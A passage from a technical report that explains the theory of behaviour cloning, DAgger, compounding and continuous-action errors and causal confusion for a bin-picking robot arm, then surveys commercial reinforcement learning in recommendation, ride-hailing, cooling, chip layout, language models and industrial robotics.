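
Behaviour cloning adjusts a policy π to make this average as small as possible:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is one of N recorded situations, aᵢ is what the demonstrator (the "expert") did in it, and ℓ is a loss that measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action. If the robot chooses from a list of actions, the usual loss is −log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), the log loss. It is 0.11 when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 when that probability is 10%. If the action is a set of numbers, such as joint speeds, a common loss is the squared distance between the policy's numbers and the expert's.

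This average includes only situations from the expert's attempts. Once the robot runs by itself, its own actions determine what it sees next, so it may reach situations the average doesn't include.

### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the bin-picking arm takes T actions to move a part, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total error. In situations from the demonstrations, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε.

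As long as the arm has made no mistake, it is in a situation that the expert could have reached, so its chance of a mistake at the next step is still ε. Its chance of having made at least one mistake by step t is therefore at most tε. After a mistake the arm may be somewhere unfamiliar, and the training loss gives no information about what it will do there. The worst case is that every later step goes badly. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and the total over the task is at most

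ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

If ε is only an average over the task, the mistakes may all fall at the start, where they do the most damage. That roughly doubles the total, to T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is also the largest possible loss over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a policy that is 99% accurate on the demonstrations. The actual loss can be smaller, even if the arm never recovers from a mistake. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and no recovery, 63% of attempts go wrong at some point, and on average 37 of the 100 steps are bad.

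The bound can't be improved in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner receives the previous correct answer as input during training, but its own previous answer during use. For a training error rate of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes over 100 steps.

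### DAgger: labels for the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings. The policy then runs the robot, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached. Training starts again on the combined data, and the cycle repeats. Over time, the data come to include situations caused by the policy's own errors.

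To see why this helps, imagine an attempt in which the expert controls all T steps. Now let the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls them all, with the expert taking any remaining steps. Each change matters only if the learner and the expert would choose differently at the step handed over, which happens with an average probability of ε, this time measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the T changes together add at most uTε.

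With u = 1, ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 instead of 100. The table keeps ε at 0.01 and shows how the gap widens as the task gets longer.

| Steps (T) | Worst case for plain cloning (T²ε, but never more than T) | Average number of bad steps if the robot never recovers | Bound when ε holds in the learner's own situations and u = 1 (Tε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 0.5 |
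| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 200 | 114 | 2 |

u depends on the task. If the gripper nudges a part out of line, an expert can correct this in a few steps and u is small. If the part falls behind the conveyor, no expert can get it back, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε.

The comparison of 100 with 1 also assumes the same ε in both cases. A learner gets into more varied situations than an expert, so a policy that is 99% accurate on clean demonstrations may be less accurate on DAgger's data. Ross and colleagues proved that after about T rounds, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the data. Their proof assumes unlimited attempts in each round and a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The loss of a neural network generally isn't.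 With a fixed number of attempts per round, the guarantee takes on the order of T² rounds, although they expected that a finer analysis could reduce this to about T.

A more practical difficulty is the expert's time. In one of the original tests, on the video game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could label any number of situations. A human expert has to say what command they would have given at each instant, without feeling how the robot responds. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider this impractical in many settings. Robotics laboratories still refine their imitation-trained models with methods built on DAgger, according to Vedder in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct a model on every new task until it is reliable, and argues for imitation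 followed by RL.

### When plain cloning is enough

Behaviour cloning often works much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to how well the demonstrations cover the situations the learner reaches. If the learner reaches each situation at most C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most TCuε. With C = 5, u = 1 and the earlier values of ε and T, this bound is 5. When C is finite, they proposed using a simulator to find which situations the learner reaches and adjusting the training to match, without consulting the expert again. If the learner reaches situations the expert never visits, C is infinite and someone has to supply new labels.

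In the easiest case, the policy is flexible enough to copy the expert perfectly, and more data can drive ε towards zero. Spencer and colleagues found that popular imitation benchmarks fell into this case and that plain cloning did very well on them. Good benchmark scores therefore don't show that compounding errors are no longer a problem.

In 2024 Foster and colleagues showed that the dependence on T can disappear altogether. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the theorem. It assumes that training minimises the log loss and that the expert's own policy is among the |Π| candidates that training can choose from. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with n demonstrations the shortfall in expected reward is at most about

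R · log|Π| / n

where R is the most reward that one attempt can earn.

A simple example shows why the error need not grow with T, the number of steps in an attempt. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in more than 1% of attempts. The chance that it still matches every action in 2,000 independent demonstrations is less than 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any policy this unreliable fits all the data is below 0.2%. These figures are the same whether each demonstration has ten steps or a thousand, because the calculation counts whole attempts. Ross and Bagnell started from an error rate per step and multiplied by T twice, once for the number of chances to go wrong and once for the reward that going wrong could lose. Foster's group bounded the chance of going wrong anywhere in an attempt. If the only reward is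 1 for a part on the belt, going wrong loses at most 1.

If the possible reward grows with the length of the task, R puts one factor of T back into the formula. If the expert varies their actions at random, halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A neural network also has vastly more than a million possible settings, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many demonstrations to record.

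Sriraman and colleagues studied imitation of an expert who makes mistakes. In their model, a random action replaces the right one with probability η at each step, and the learner has to do as well as the expert would without these slips. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows roughly like (1 − η)⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, this factor is 2.7 if η is 1%, 169 if it is 5% and about 38,000 if it is 10%. At 10%, only about one demonstration in 38,000 would be free of slips. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, as in DAgger, the requirement grows only like a power of T.

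The experiments used arithmetic problems, not robots. A person driving a robot arm doesn't make independent random errors and usually corrects a slip within a second or so, so these factors probably overstate the problem for robot demonstrations. They are still a reason to discard bad demonstrations and to keep asking for corrections.

### Why continuous actions are harder

The example with a million candidates depended on policies that match the expert exactly. That is possible when the actions are moves in a board game, but a robot's commands are real numbers. If the expert turns a joint by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.01, that counts as a mistake. A policy that is off by even this much at every step has an ε of 1.

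Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured errors by their size, and found that small ones can grow exponentially. One of their simplified examples has a single number x, the distance from where the robot should be. Without correction, x grows by, say, 10% at each step, and in one version of the task it also switches sides. The expert never strays from the target, so the demonstrations don't show which version is real. Close to the target, any smooth policy behaves like a correction of k times x, so each step multiplies x by 1.1 + k in one version and by −1.1 + k in the other. No value of k makes the error shrink in both. Setting k to −1.1, for example, removes the error in the first version but more than doubles it at every step in the second.

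Their main theorem covers tasks that look much safer, in which disturbances die out quickly whether the expert is in control or the robot does nothing. Even then, in some tasks the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131. If the robot is unstable without control, like a balancing machine, the factor can be 2ᵀ, which exceeds 1,000 after ten steps.

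The theorem for stable tasks applies to smooth policies that react only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The theorem for unstable tasks applies to every policy. Both assume that the learner doesn't know the physics, can't practise, and has demonstrations that stay within a narrow range. Adding rewards to the recorded data doesn't help, because the data still doesn't cover what happens away from the expert's path.

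Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of the hard but stable tasks. As training went on, the cloned policy predicted held-out demonstrations better but performed the task worse. Random commands outperformed every trained policy because the system damped them out. Two popular techniques reduced the problem. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot carries them out before it takes a new observation, avoided exponential growth in error.

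Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in errors if the robot is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms are close to stable in this sense, since the policy only chooses a target position and a fast conventional controller moves the arm there. For less stable robots, the researchers proved that it helps to disturb the robot slightly during some demonstrations and record how the expert responds. This makes Ross and colleagues' repeated rounds of questions unnecessary, at least if the expert can recover from small disturbances. In simulated running tasks, added noise worked about as well as more elaborate interactive methods.

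Some robot models avoid continuous actions by rounding each command to one of a fixed set of values. The policy can then match the expert exactly, but the rounding causes small errors, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that these can compound too. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the rounding error adds to the error from limited data and remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

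### Causal confusion

A cloned policy can also predict the expert's actions from the wrong clues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so a policy that relies on it has a low training loss. On the road, however, that policy brakes only if the light is already on, and so ignores the pedestrian in front of the car. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian and drives better.

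De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in simple control tasks and Atari games when they added the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, these policies predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A policy that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for one that couldn't.

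The previous action causes trouble so often that *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats it as a separate "copycat problem". In a bin-picking recording, the gripper stays closed for dozens of steps while the arm carries a part. A policy that simply repeats its previous action is then right at nearly every step but fails when the arm should release the part.

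Spencer and colleagues dispute that the problem is about causes. In these experiments the policy had all the relevant information, so with unlimited and varied data and a flexible enough policy, cloning would produce the right rule. They see the problem as another case of the learner drifting away from the situations the expert encountered, made worse by features that depend on the learner's own past actions. Their explanation favours more varied data and using a simulator as remedies. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to act on many different subsets of its inputs, then found the best subset either by asking the expert or by trying the resulting policies and comparing their rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of the demonstrator's gaze to guide the policy's attention.

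Trying out policies is already a simple form of trial and error. It quickly exposes a false clue, because a car that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking earns a poor reward, however well it predicts the actions in the recordings.

### Why trial and error needs a starting point

RL avoids much of the trouble with cloning, because the robot practises in the situations it reaches itself and the reward replaces the expert's labels. RL can also find better methods than the expert's, but getting started is difficult. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the robot receives a reward only if all 20 are right. A robot that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. At 3,000 attempts a day, the first success would take nearly a year on average. Until then every attempt has the same return, zero, so the algorithm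 has no basis for preferring one action to another. A real arm has far more than two options at each moment.

The difficulty comes from the late reward more than from the number of choices. If each attempt stopped at the first wrong choice, the robot would learn one right answer from each failure and would need at most 20 failures. Dense rewards work in a similar way but carry the risks of bad design that Irpan described. The robot can also practise reaching many different states before it receives any reward. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) found this useful in simulated navigation tasks.

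Imitation makes early successes much more likely. A cloned policy that gets each of the 20 choices right 92.3% of the time completes the task in about 20% of attempts. It would be useless in a factory, but it succeeds some 200,000 times as often as random choice. Its chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

Eight attempts take the bin-picking arm about four minutes, so RL would usually have a success to learn from almost at once.

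Experiments with language models show the same effect. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding models only for producing a particular quotation. Models that had seen the quotation in earlier training quickly learned to produce it, but RL failed with models that gave the quotation almost no probability.

The figure of 0.83 depends on the attempts being independent, which may not be true for a robot. Suppose the arm always succeeds when the part is in certain positions, which make up a fifth of the total, and always fails otherwise. Its overall success rate is still 20%, but for any given position, eight attempts are no better than one, and the arm learns nothing about the positions where it fails. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that a single pretrained policy tended to produce nearly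 identical actions, while three policies trained separately on the same data varied more. *TMRL* (2026) found that on a simulated task with cubes, ordinary cloned policies never succeeded from unfamiliar starting positions, however many attempts they had.

A good starting policy for RL therefore needs some variety as well as a reasonable success rate. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) makes this precise by requiring the policy to keep some chance of taking every action the demonstrator might take. The size of that chance affects the resources that later RL needs. Ordinary cloning can fail to meet this requirement where data are sparse, because the policy may put all its probability on an action that appears only once or twice.

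The variety can also disappear later. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that training with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, can make the best answer exponentially unlikely even while the average reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls for a long time because the policy uses a fairly good method so often that it almost never tries the best one, much like Irpan's simulated runner that learned to travel on its back.

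### Applying the theorems to one robot

These results don't predict how often a particular arm will drop a part. The T²ε bound is an upper limit, and a robot that recovers easily may stay far below it. The exponential results prove that hard tasks exist, but not whether picking up bearing rings is one of them. Most of the formulas also leave out constant factors, and several of their quantities are hard to measure. To find u, for example, a developer would have to know the worst consequence of every possible wrong action.

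The number of steps, T, is also partly a design choice. A ten-second task has 100 steps if the policy sends ten commands a second and 500 if it sends fifty. At the same ε, the quadratic bound would be 25 times as high for the faster policy, even though its quicker reactions might make the arm more reliable. If the slower policy chose actions in chunks of ten, it would make only ten decisions instead of 100.

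The loss on held-out demonstrations is easy to measure but predicts success poorly. In Pong, in the driving game and in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, better predictions of the expert went with worse performance. The theory is more useful for deciding what to test. A developer can start the arm from positions the demonstrator never reached, push a part out of place halfway through an attempt, and check whether the failures are scattered or always occur in the same corner of the bin. Scattered failures suggest that RL will find successes to learn from, but if every attempt in one corner fails, the developer probably needs to collect new demonstrations there first.

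## Reinforcement learning in commercial use outside robotics

Practical uses of deep RL have multiplied since Irpan found only two convincing ones in early 2018. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists systems in nine areas outside robotics, including video recommendation, advertising, ride-hailing, stock control and language models. The claim that business barely uses RL is therefore out of date, at least for large software companies. Outside language models, though, RL usually makes one narrow decision inside a bigger system, and Rawat puts the typical gain over the previous method at one or two percent.

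### Small gains on large platforms

YouTube recommends videos in two stages. Several systems each select a short list from a catalogue of millions, and a ranking model then chooses from the combined list. According to Rawat, engineers used RL to train one of the systems that select short lists and judged it by how long people watched. Training it by trial and error on real viewers would have been costly, so it learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown.

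The records over-represented videos that those recommenders chose often. To correct for this, the engineers weighted each record by π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the video and β is the estimated probability that the old system would. A video that the new policy would choose 4% of the time and the old one 1% of the time gets a weight of four. They capped the weights at about 20, because a few huge weights can make learning erratic. Raising the cap to about 148 cut watch time by 0.52%.

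A second correction accounted for the policy nominating a whole list of videos. Suppose it draws 16 times and gives one video a 20% chance each time. That video already has a 97% chance of making the list (1 − 0.8¹⁶), so raising its chance further adds little. The engineers multiplied each update by 16(1 − π)¹⁵, where π is the video's chance on each draw. This multiplier is close to 16 for a rarely chosen video but about 0.56 for this one. In a live test the correction raised watch time by 0.85% over the previous version, although people watched 0.16% fewer videos.

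The test doesn't show that planning ahead produced the gain, because the engineers didn't compare the policy with one that ignored later rewards. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, a 2026 paper on recommendation, builds on the method, again using only recorded data for learning.

Looking ahead matters more clearly in ride-hailing, because every trip moves a driver. Every few seconds, Lyft's software gathers the open requests and free drivers and finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how RL came to set those scores. The software keeps an estimate, V(s), of what a driver in situation s (mainly a place and time) will earn over the following hours. Leaving out cancellations, the score of a trip is

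r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the fare, d is the length of the trip, and s′ is the driver's situation afterwards. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225, and a ride pays $45. If the ride ends downtown, where the driver can expect to earn another $200, the score is $20, ignoring the discount. If it ends in a quiet suburb where the driver can expect only $150, the score is −$30, and the driver would do better to wait. After each match, the software moves V(s) towards r + γᵈV(s′), so the estimates follow changes in the market.

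Lyft tested the new method by switching RL on and off in blocks of several hours for weeks, because two separate groups of riders would have shared the same drivers. Requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year, but this figure is less certain because it comes from the company's internal model. Lyft introduced the method in all its markets in 2021 and was still refining it when the 2023 paper appeared.

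Lyft's system is unusual because it learns while in use. According to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), developers of most deployed RL systems train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it only when performance declines.

Rawat also describes these five systems:

| System | What RL learned | Compared with | Result | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride-hailing | Future value of a driver's location | Existing dispatcher | Driver income up 1.3% across five cities | Full deployment |
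| Meta ad bidding | About two dozen settings of a bidding formula | The old settings | Main performance measure up 0.16% to 0.17% | Two one-week tests on live ads |
| Alibaba stock control | How much of each product to order | Simulation of the old method | One to two days' less stock, no more shortages | Over 100,000 products in October 2025 |
| YouTube video compression | How finely to encode each frame | Standard controller | 4% fewer bits | Part of YouTube's live traffic |
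| Chinese budget hotels | Average room discount | Weighted mix of similar hotels | Revenue per available room up 11.8% | Chain adopted it after a five-hotel pilot |

Video compression has the closest connection to the game experiments. DeepMind turned compression into a contest for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment. MuZero scored +1 if it beat its own recent record on a video and −1 if it didn't.

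Meta's gain was only a fraction of a percent, but each of its tests covered about 50 billion ad displays, and at that scale such a gain can pay for a research team. Meta also kept its risks low by using neural networks only during training and then copying the improved settings into the bidding formula it already trusted.

### Cooling: prediction or reinforcement learning?

DeepMind's early example of real-world impact was the cooling of Google's data centres. Rawat doesn't count it as a confirmed use of RL, because the controller may have relied on prediction and optimisation alone. An engineer can use supervised learning to train a network on old records to predict energy use, then search for the settings with the lowest predicted use. This becomes RL when the controller also learns from the results of its own choices and takes account of their later effects.

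In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a borderline case. Working with Trane, a supplier of building controls, they ran the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use commercial building, using an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 safety and comfort limits. The controller discarded any combination that might break a limit, allowing a margin for differences between the networks' predictions, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it tried a combination with less certain predictions to gather information.

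The networks retrained daily on the results, which makes this a form of RL, but their horizon was only 15 minutes. Hand-written rules set how many chillers to run, the choice with the longest-lasting effects, so RL did little of the long-term planning.

Old records were less useful than the team had hoped because the conventional controller followed fixed rules and rarely changed many of its settings. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use well while ignoring the settings, so they were poor guides for choosing them. The cloned policies that predicted demonstrations better but drove worse had a similar problem. The team wrote tests based on known physics to expose the problem. It eventually trained only on data from the RL controller, although it had about ten times as much from the conventional one.

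The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site, and the team compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. RL used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as well. Trane had tuned its own controller beforehand, which makes the result more convincing. These were temporary trials, and they took a lot of specialist work. The team had to write 59 rules for the settings alone, and found no standard RL algorithm that worked without major changes.

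### Google's chip layouts and the dispute over them

AlphaChip, another Google system, uses RL to design chips. It places a chip's large components on a grid one at a time and gets a single reward for the finished layout. Rawat reports that Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, a 2026 follow-up, argues that AlphaChip needs many attempts because the reward comes so late. It also points out that a good layout depends on other factors besides short wires, such as power delivery, and proposes learning the reward from layouts by human experts.

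Google manufactured the chips, which shows that the layouts were good enough, but not that RL produced better ones than other methods would have. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's released code against alternatives, including a strengthened version of simulated annealing, a much older method that makes random changes and accepts some bad ones to avoid getting stuck. They used a commercial design tool to measure the power, speed and area of the finished layouts, and published their data and scripts. They concluded that nobody had yet confirmed how well Google's method works on larger designs, or the benefits of its pretraining.

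The subtitle of Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), calls the doubts "unfounded skepticism". Pretraining makes the dispute hard for outsiders to settle. A company with many similar designs can train on earlier chips and reuse that training on later ones, but its best test cases are private. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the tool is useful to Google, but showing that it beats the best conventional tools would take a comparison that both sides accept.

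### Why Microsoft closed Project Bonsai

Microsoft tried to sell RL to ordinary industrial firms. In 2018 it bought a start-up called Bonsai. eeNews Europe's *Microsoft acquires AI startup to build brains for autonomous systems* described Bonsai's platform as especially suited to robotics, energy and manufacturing. Microsoft said an expert would specify what a machine had to learn, RL would train a controller in simulation, and the controller would then run the real machine. It said customers would need no background in AI. According to Microsoft, engineers at the chemicals company SCG, an early user, did some of the coding themselves.

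In February 2023, *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft had cut an industrial team known internally as Project Bonsai, about four months after forming it. Support for Bonsai ended that October, according to a news item on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's website, which linked the closures to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft also announced the end of AirSim, a related simulator. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener), the company promised to keep investing in AI and gave no technical reason.

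A change in corporate priorities is therefore the best-supported explanation, although the evidence for the OpenAI connection is second-hand. None of these accounts gives the controllers as a reason for the closure. Still, Microsoft would have had less reason to close the service if it had been earning a lot of money. Bonsai's market was also difficult because each customer had a different machine and needed a suitable simulation of it. Luo and colleagues needed extensive help from cooling experts for just two buildings.

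Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from stratospheric balloons, is a clearer example of a business failing for reasons other than its RL. Behdin and colleagues count the balloons' RL controller among the field's landmark achievements. Loon closed in 2021 because it couldn't lower the cost of its service enough.

### Language models, the large exception

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can serve as an RL policy whose actions are tokens. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, using RL from human feedback. As Rawat describes, the model first learned by imitation from answers that people had written. People then compared pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. Finally, PPO adjusted the language model to increase the average of

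R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, R is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is the imitation-trained model it started from. β now stands for the strength of a penalty on answers that have become much more likely than they were under π₀. If β is 0.5, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 1.15 points. Without the penalty, the model could learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates, much as Irpan's simulated robot tipped over a block to collect its reward. OpenAI used the same method for the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

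More recently, developers have turned to problems with checkable answers. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) describes training a small model this way. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks whether each final answer is correct, and PPO makes the successful solutions more likely. The check takes very little computation. For code, a program can run tests instead.

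Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, gets its reward from users. Behdin and colleagues report that it handles over 400 million requests a day and that each round of releasing a model and collecting new data takes about two hours. One RL-trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

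Language models suit RL largely because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives them the strong starting policy that RL needs. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining led to better RL results in Cursor's own coding model.

Language models can also practise easily. To reset a maths problem, a computer only has to present the prompt again. It can run thousands of attempts at once, and a wrong answer breaks nothing. Training also differs less from use than it does in robotics, because the model produces text or code in both. Cursor, for example, trains Composer 2 in a close copy of the environment where customers use it. Language models therefore have most of the advantages that made RL work in games, and the skills they practise are useful in themselves.

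### How much of the training is RL?

Published figures from 2026 on RL's share of training measure different things. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing power for RL, with the rest going to pretraining, rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are very small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. In the simplified theory of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), RL's best share first rises and then falls as the total computing budget grows, and pretraining always gets the largest share.

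Commercial figures are higher. The digital agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor used more computing power to train Composer 1.5 after pretraining than was used to pretrain the original model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) quotes an outside estimate that Cursor's later training used about 85% of the total computing power. Both figures may include training other than RL. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on an open model that another developer had pretrained, so it could use its own budget for the later stages.

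The share also depends on whether one counts calculations or chip time. The research group Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because the model spends much of RL generating its attempts. If RL accounts for 28% of the calculations and runs at 10% of peak speed, while pretraining runs at 25%, RL takes up about 49% of the chip time.

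Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). This measures demand for data, not computing power, but it suggests that RL has become a major part of training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* cautions that there is little data on the returns from more RL, but notes that RL can teach models tasks they couldn't do before, however long they worked on them.

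### What the successes share, and what a robot cell lacks

Rawat describes the conditions under which RL has succeeded outside robotics. Language models add two more, a strong starting policy and practice that takes very few resources. The table shows how these conditions apply to the bin-picking arm.

| Condition | Example | Does the bin-picking cell meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affect later situations | A Lyft trip moves the driver | Yes, each grip shifts the pile |
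| Many decisions with quick feedback | DiDi matches tens of millions of trips a day | Partly, with 3,000 cycles a day |
| A reliable automatic score | A program checks a maths answer | Partly: a sensor can detect a part on the belt but may miss a scratch |
| Mistakes are cheap and reversible | A wrong answer breaks nothing | Partly: the arm can retry a dropped part but can't undo a collision |
| A good starting policy | A pretrained language model | Yes, with demonstrations or a programmed routine |
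| A trusted system to limit or replace the policy | Conventional cooling controls | Usually |
| Records of varied actions | YouTube let some recommendations vary at random | No, if the old robot always repeated the same motions |
| A fair test against the old method | Lyft switched RL on and off | Yes |
| Small gains are worth a lot | Meta's 50 billion ad displays | Not for a single cell |

A robot cell is easier to test than a ride-hailing market. The arm could switch between its old and new controllers every hour. If the cycles are independent, about 2,300 with each controller would usually be enough to distinguish a 98% success rate from 99%, and the arm could complete them in under two days.

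Getting enough attempts is a bigger problem. One robot arm would need about nine years to make ten million attempts, which is fewer than the number of matches DiDi makes in a day. A simulator or a large fleet can provide the additional attempts, and robot developers increasingly combine simulation with the training method used for language models, with imitation in place of pretraining.

The hardest condition to meet may be that the gain must cover the cost of development. A 1% increase in output from one arm is 30 extra parts a day, or about 14 minutes of work, which would never pay for a team of specialists. RL makes more financial sense if a thousand arms can use the same policy or if the gain is much larger, like the 42% rise in throughput that Humanoid reported.

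### Successes, failures and silence

Companies are often the only ones who can test RL on live customers or equipment, and their best tests are very good. Lyft and Luo's team alternated between the old and new systems under similar conditions and used baselines that engineers had already tuned. Such tests can show that RL did better in one company at one time, but not how often RL projects succeed.

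If 100 companies tried RL systems that made no difference, and each ran one test at the usual 95% confidence level, two or three would see a significant improvement by chance. If only those companies published, readers would see only successes. Repeating a test makes such chance results much less likely. Meta's two tests both showed significant gains, which would happen by luck only about once in 1,600 times if the tests were independent.

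Early results can also overstate a system's benefits if the company chooses where to try it. Alibaba's first pilot covered a hand-picked tenth of its international products and cut stock by 9.5 days' worth. When the company extended the system to all its international products, it estimated a cut of only one day's worth. The two figures come from different kinds of comparison, but the choice of products probably explains some of the difference.

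Abandoned projects are harder to learn from. The statement Greener quotes doesn't include how many customers had a Bonsai controller in daily use or what happened to those controllers afterwards. Companies may also keep successes quiet, since manufacturers have little reason to describe a profitable RL controller to competitors. Nearly all of Rawat's confirmed cases come from a few very large technology companies, which have the most to gain from RL but also publish more research than most manufacturers.

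## Surveys and market figures on learning robots in industry

Reports on single RL projects can't show how common RL is in working robots. Surveys and market statistics are broader, but their evidence is indirect. Research surveys assess what people have demonstrated, and market figures count robots without recording how their makers trained them. Together they suggest that RL has reached some commercial robots, mainly ones that walk. They also suggest that ordinary industrial robots still far outsell humanoids, even on the highest estimates of humanoid sales.

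### Six levels of real-world success

In their 2024 survey, Tang and colleagues graded studies of RL on robots by the most realistic setting in which each method had worked. They modelled their scale on the levels of autonomous driving and a readiness scale for machine learning. The right-hand column shows how Tang and colleagues' scale applies to the bin-picking arm.

| Level | Where the method has worked | Bin-picking example |
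|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only | A simulated arm and bin |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | One kind of part under fixed lighting |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | Several parts, bins and kinds of lighting |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation | One cell on a working production line |
| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operation | Cells in several plants with different parts |
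| 5 | Commercial product | Customers buy the arm with the policy installed |

The grade shows how far a method has progressed on its own task, regardless of the task's difficulty. A policy that picks up one kind of ring can reach level 5, while a robot that tidies any mock kitchen in a laboratory can reach level 2 at most. Level 5 doesn't require a particular success rate or number of sales.

Tang and colleagues based their grades only on the experiments each paper reported, and they warn that the grades are partly subjective because many papers described a single real-world trial. The survey concentrates on work with at least some real-world success, so it can't show what share of RL research is never tested outside simulation. Its evidence of commercial use comes largely from companies' own announcements.

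### Walking is ahead of handling objects

Four-legged walking was the most mature skill in 2024. Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Swiss-Mile had all reported using RL in their robots' controllers, for work such as industrial inspection and delivery. Tang and colleagues credit the skill's maturity partly to cheap, standard hardware and partly to stability, since a four-legged robot is less likely than a two-legged one to fall after a small control error. The mature controllers learned in simulation, whereas four-legged robots that learned in the real world had mostly worked only in limited laboratory conditions.

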